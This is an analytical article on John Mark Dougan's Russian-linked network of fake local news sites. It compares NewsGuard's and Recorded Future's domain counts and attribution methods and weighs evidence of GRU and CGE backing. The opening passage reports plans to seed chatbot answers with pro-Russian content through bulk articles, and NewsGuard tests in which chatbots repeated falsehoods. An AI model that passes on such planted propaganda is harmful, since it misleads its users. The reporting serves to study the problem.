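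*Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that files from Dougan's devices show plans to get pro-Russian content into chatbots' answers. This would give the bulk articles a second use, because a chatbot can draw on a page that no person has shared. The plans do not show that he succeeded.

The 32 percent figure is for models from 2024, and NewsGuard's later tests used other false claims from the news, so the results do not form a single trend. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the rate for ten leading chatbots rose from 18 to 35 percent between August 2024 and August 2025. Their makers meanwhile gave them web access and had them decline fewer questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), both changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more falsehoods. In January 2026, the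 rate was just over 28 percent for 11 chatbots tested on ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a test closer in subject to the one from 2024, since it used false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories. They were also less likely than search engines to pass on a falsehood uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

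## The Houston Post and the domains of May 2024: NewsGuard and Recorded Future compared

Recorded Future examined 120 new sites in June 2024 but described planted stories on only two, one of which was the Houston Post. The real newspaper of that name closed in 1995. On 28 May 2024, the site using its name, houstonpost.org, published an article claiming that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had helped a Russian steelmaker called Red October evade EU sanctions through Kazakhstan. The article noted that the European Parliament elections were less than two weeks away.

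As with the Pfizer and Highgrove stories, the source was a YouTube video, in which "Eva Lang", supposedly a German journalist connected with the Greens, made the accusation. Recorded Future's analysts thought she was probably a deepfake, and its linguists doubted that the speaker's native language was German. The video had about 2,700 views by early June. Pro-Russian accounts promoted it, and the story also appeared on the news portal GhanaWeb under the name of a first-time author.

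The other site was French, and its planted video was about a student who had supposedly died in police custody in Paris. Recorded Future attributes both videos to the same people, partly because both YouTube channels dated from 22 July 2022. But elsewhere in its report it dates the French channel to September 2022, so the matching date may be a mistake.

Houstonpost.org is on the list of domains at the end of Recorded Future's June report. Sadeghi's report came out the day after the von der Leyen story and does not mention the site. She names fewer than twenty of her 167 sites, so readers cannot check whether the Houston Post is one of them. It probably is, because both organizations described the same burst of registrations in May.

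### Two counts of one network

| | NewsGuard | Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| First sites found | 15 | 12 |
| New domains | 132, from 6–12 May | 120, nearly all from 10–12 May |
| Domains still empty | 22 | No separate count |
| Total | 167 | None given |

NewsGuard's and Recorded Future's dates are compatible, since most of the registrations could have come in the last three days of NewsGuard's range. That range is the week in which Dougan mostly ignored Sadeghi's messages. On 11 May, he replied "If you only knew" when she told him that he seemed very busy.

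NewsGuard's three groups add up to 169, two more than its total. It may have counted two domains in more than one group, but Sadeghi doesn't explain the difference. NewsGuard and Recorded Future also grouped the sites differently. The Flagstaff Post is one of NewsGuard's first 15, but Recorded Future lists it as new. Recorded Future's list of new sites also includes the Georgia Gazette and the Pennsylvania Messenger, two of NewsGuard's 22 empty domains. Subtracting one total from the other therefore does not show how many domains only NewsGuard found.

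Both figures include domains that were not working newspapers. Recorded Future's first twelve included XposedEm, a forum where "BadVolf" offered cryptocurrency for damaging information about two officials pursuing Donald Trump in court. Of NewsGuard's 167 domains, 116 were active when Sadeghi published. Another 22 were empty, displaying only a web server's default test page, and she called them "sleeper sites" that the operators could activate at any time. She appears to have been right about at least one, georgiagazette.us, which by June was among eight copies of the Boston Times that Recorded Future had found.

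### Fake papers and daily newspapers

NewsGuard's press release of 29 May described all 167 websites as posing as local news. Two weeks later, NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) put the number at 64. The lower figure fits the domain names much better, since many of the new ones, such as conservativecamp.org, policypaddock.com and republicripple.com, suggest politics rather than a place. Only about two dozen of the domains on Recorded Future's list refer to an American city or state, so NewsGuard's 64 probably also includes earlier sites and some with vaguer titles.

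NewsGuard needed those 64 sites for its headline that fake local news sites now outnumbered real local newspaper sites in the United States. It had counted 1,265 pink slime sites and 1,213 daily newspapers. Without Dougan's 64, it would have counted 1,201 pink slime sites, or 12 fewer than the newspapers.

The claim still holds, narrowly, when inactive domains are excluded. At the end of May, 51 of the 167 domains were inactive. Even if all 51 were among the 64 supposed local papers, 13 working ones would remain, for a total of 1,214 fakes, one more than the number of real papers.

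The comparison is more doubtful than the arithmetic. It leaves out weekly newspapers, which make up most of America's local press. The other 1,201 sites belong mainly to American partisan groups on the left and right, and "fake" is a strong word for some of these sites. NewsGuard also wrote that when someone sees a site claiming to cover local news, it is now more likely than not to be fake. That does not follow, because people do not choose websites at random, and few readers in Houston are likely to have come across houstonpost.org.

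### How each organization found the sites

Recorded Future's work on the first twelve sites is more thorough than NewsGuard's, and others can repeat it. Matomo, the analytics software on the falconeye.tech server, gives each site a number, and a visitor's browser sends that number to the server when a page loads. The analysts sent the server one number after another, and it returned the code 204 for each of the twelve valid numbers and 400 for any other. They then matched the numbers to domains by checking which number each site sent.

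The TLS certificates alone would have linked the sites only within three separate groups. One certificate covered DC Weekly, Clear Story News and the tracking server, another covered the Boston Times and two more American titles, and a third covered three British-themed sites. The tracker connected all three groups.

Neither clue helped with the domains of May 2024, because the new sites did not use the tracker and the operators had moved them to American servers rented from DigitalOcean. Recorded Future looked instead for Cloudflare registrations that resembled the earlier ones and for image files with the same names. The Flyover Beacon and the Harrisburg Chronicle had both rewritten the same Epoch Times story, and the file name of the picture on each site also ended with the same number, 1331, and the same dimensions. People working separately might both keep the headline when copying the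 picture, but the identical ending suggests that one program processed both copies.

Recorded Future found such matches on a majority of the new sites. For the rest, the case depends more on registration patterns, which are weaker evidence. The evidence linking Dougan himself to the network also comes mostly from the older sites. One exception is ukpoliticking.com: the investigative group Bellingcat found that he had shared its address in a since-deleted Telegram post, and Recorded Future traced the site to the Moscow server it already knew about.

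Sadeghi explains less about how she found the May domains. She mentions shared Cloudflare nameservers and, for the 22 empty domains, a cybersecurity researcher who asked not to be named. Both organizations therefore relied partly on the same clue, so their similar counts corroborate each other less than counts from two unrelated methods would. Sadeghi also cited Recorded Future's May report to support her findings, and in 2025 Recorded Future named NewsGuard among the organizations that had "broadly corroborated" its own.

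NewsGuard and Recorded Future seem to contradict each other about the tracker. Sadeghi writes that "nearly all of the websites" shared an identification tracker with Falcon Eye, while Recorded Future says that the new sites had dropped it. If Sadeghi means the Matomo tracker, her statement cannot be true of all 167 sites, because Recorded Future found only twelve Matomo numbers in use in April, and an empty domain with a default test page has no tracking code. The statement could be true of her first 15 sites, and perhaps she wrote it before the total grew. But she attributes it to domain records, and Matomo numbers are in a page's code, so she may have meant some other identifier.

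### What prompted the new domains

Recorded Future published its first report on 9 May, and the operators registered most of the new domains over the next three days. The company concluded that the operators had "likely reacted to recent industry and media reporting", which would include its own report.

But the operators had begun replacing sites earlier. Someone registered CentralRecord.org on 30 April, and by 7 May the Boston Times was redirecting visitors there. Dougan denied any connection to the site when Sadeghi asked him about it, and it soon went inactive. At least one replacement was therefore ready before Recorded Future published anything. If many of NewsGuard's 132 domains dated from 6 to 8 May, that would weaken Recorded Future's explanation further, but Sadeghi gives no daily figures.

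The new domains may not have taken long to prepare. Names like policypatch, policypath and policypeak look like the output of a program prompted for alliterative titles, which could have produced a hundred in minutes. The coming presidential election was a sufficient reason to create them.

The technical changes, especially the decision to drop the tracker, are stronger evidence of a reaction. One of the network's French sites also went offline after the report came out. Most likely, the operators were already planning to expand, and the publicity made them hurry and take more care. Sadeghi's questions may have had the same effect, since Dougan knew from her which sites she had found.

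### The question of Russian state support

In the spring of 2024, neither organization could show that the Russian state was paying Dougan or giving him orders. Sadeghi had spent hours examining the backgrounds of his videos and the faces of people who appeared with him. A French official told NewsGuard that the network was part of Project Lakhta, an influence operation that Prigozhin had financed, but she could not confirm it. Antibot4Navalny thought Dougan was probably "one of many cogs in the Kremlin's machine" who carried out other people's assignments.

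Recorded Future considered state support a "realistic possibility", mainly because Russian embassies and known influence networks promoted the sites' stories, and the sites republished material from InfoRos. InfoRos is a supposed news agency that Recorded Future thinks is very probably run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. State direction would explain these links, but so would a volunteer whose work Russian officials found useful.

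The documents that the Washington Post obtained in October 2024 were a different kind of evidence because they described Dougan's work from the inside. The Bangor Daily News (2024) put their number at more than 150, and the Post reported that they showed close ties to the GRU. The intelligence service that compiled the documents had its own reasons to expose him.

At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank, for trying to interfere in that year's election. The Treasury mentioned "a massive network of websites" that imitated news outlets but did not name Dougan, according to a NewsGuard article in the AI Incident Database. The EU sanctioned Dougan himself on 15 December 2025. It accused him of receiving Russian support and instructions for influencing elections, as Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026) notes.

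By September 2025, Recorded Future considered it very likely that CGE and the GRU were backing the network, a much stronger judgment than its earlier "realistic possibility". But its analysts cited the Post and the Treasury, so the new judgment is not fully independent of those sources.

### The files from Dougan's devices

On 10 November 2026, anonymous hackers published a large set of data from Dougan's devices. The German newsroom CORRECTIV and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen it in advance. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) explains that CORRECTIV received the data from a source who wishes to remain anonymous. It came as a reconstruction of Dougan's computer desktop, with chats, emails, documents, photos and browser data.

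CORRECTIV's reporters made spot checks and compared the files with other data where they could. One person whose email was among the files confirmed having sent it to Dougan. The source said the set was incomplete. Forging years of ordinary chats across several messaging services would be very hard, so most of the files are probably genuine. Someone could still have removed or altered individual items, and one confirmed email does little to show whether a particular receipt is genuine.

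According to the files, Dougan's work for CGE goes back to 2021, when the think tank was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after the website and video streams. The nationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin co-founded CGE, and his associate Valery Korovin runs it. Bernhard describes Dougan as a member of Korovin's team, which meets every few weeks in an office in central Moscow.

Yuri Khoroshevsky, whom earlier press reports had placed in the GRU's Unit 29155, was Dougan's contact there. According to Hock, in 2022 and 2023 he regularly sent proof of payment for running Dougan's fake websites. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a May 2022 message in which Khoroshevsky asked Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel. The links were about supposedly sinister American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan posted them at once.

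This is the concrete evidence of funding that Sadeghi had looked for and not found. Her inference that Dougan could hardly have worked as he did without official support now looks correct, although she had little direct evidence for it. Recorded Future's caution was reasonable given what its analysts knew at the time. The files fit particularly well with Antibot4Navalny's description of a man carrying out assignments.

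They may also explain why the New York Times and the French official had pointed to Prigozhin. Alexey Kiristaev, another member of the circle around CGE, had worked for Prigozhin's media empire. Having a former Prigozhin employee in that circle is a much weaker link than Prigozhin controlling the network, but outside observers could easily have mistaken one for the other.

The receipts that Hock describes are less useful for the American sites of 2024 because they predate the Chicago Chronicle and all the domains registered that May, including the Houston Post's. CGE probably kept paying, and the Washington Post's documents, which run to August 2024, support that. But a 2023 payment for DC Weekly's server does not prove who paid for 120 new domains a year later. The hackers' data includes a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to publish AI-generated articles in bulk. Finding houstonpost.org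 in its settings would tie the site to him more directly than any file name or nameserver.

Lyndell writes that Dougan received "virtually no money" for his work. In July 2022 he needed 165,000 rubles in the bank to apply for a residence permit, and a friend had sent him 70,000 of that so he could show the authorities his bank statement. This fits Hock's account if the think tank paid for servers and little else. It would also make Dougan's claim that no Russian authority paid him true, but only in the narrow sense that he had no government salary.

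Dougan's private messages are harder to reconcile with his public claim that the Post's documents must be fabrications. According to Lyndell, Dougan sent the article to all his friends and became convinced that one of them, Mike Jones, had leaked the information to the newspaper. He even considered suing Jones. Dougan would have had less reason to look for a leaker if he believed the documents were forged.

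Coverage of the files also varies in how much it attributes to Dougan. Hock introduces him as the man considered the architect of Storm-1516. NewsGuard, in a guide to Russian influence operations, says more cautiously that the operation's stories have appeared on websites he administers. This wording is easier to defend, since much of the evidence concerns only the websites.

### Work for a Czech site

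By 2026 Dougan had fallen out with the people he worked for. In March he was telling friends in Moscow he was almost ready to call for an uprising against internet censorship, and Korovin warned him it was not worth moving to Russia just to end up in prison.

Since February 2026 Dougan has also administered GNEWS.cz and four related sites for a Czech specialist on China, according to Voxpot's *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy*, which draws on the same hacked messages. The messages indicate that Chinese money pays for the sites. GNEWS.cz translates articles from the state broadcaster China Media Group into Czech, and the Chinese embassy in Prague has paid it thousands of dollars for advertising banners. In Voxpot's account, Dougan's client is the site's Czech owner, though some reports might suggest that China hired him. The work was much like what he had done for his own network. He moved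 the sites to new servers, built an app, arranged automatic translation into eight languages and watched the visitor numbers.
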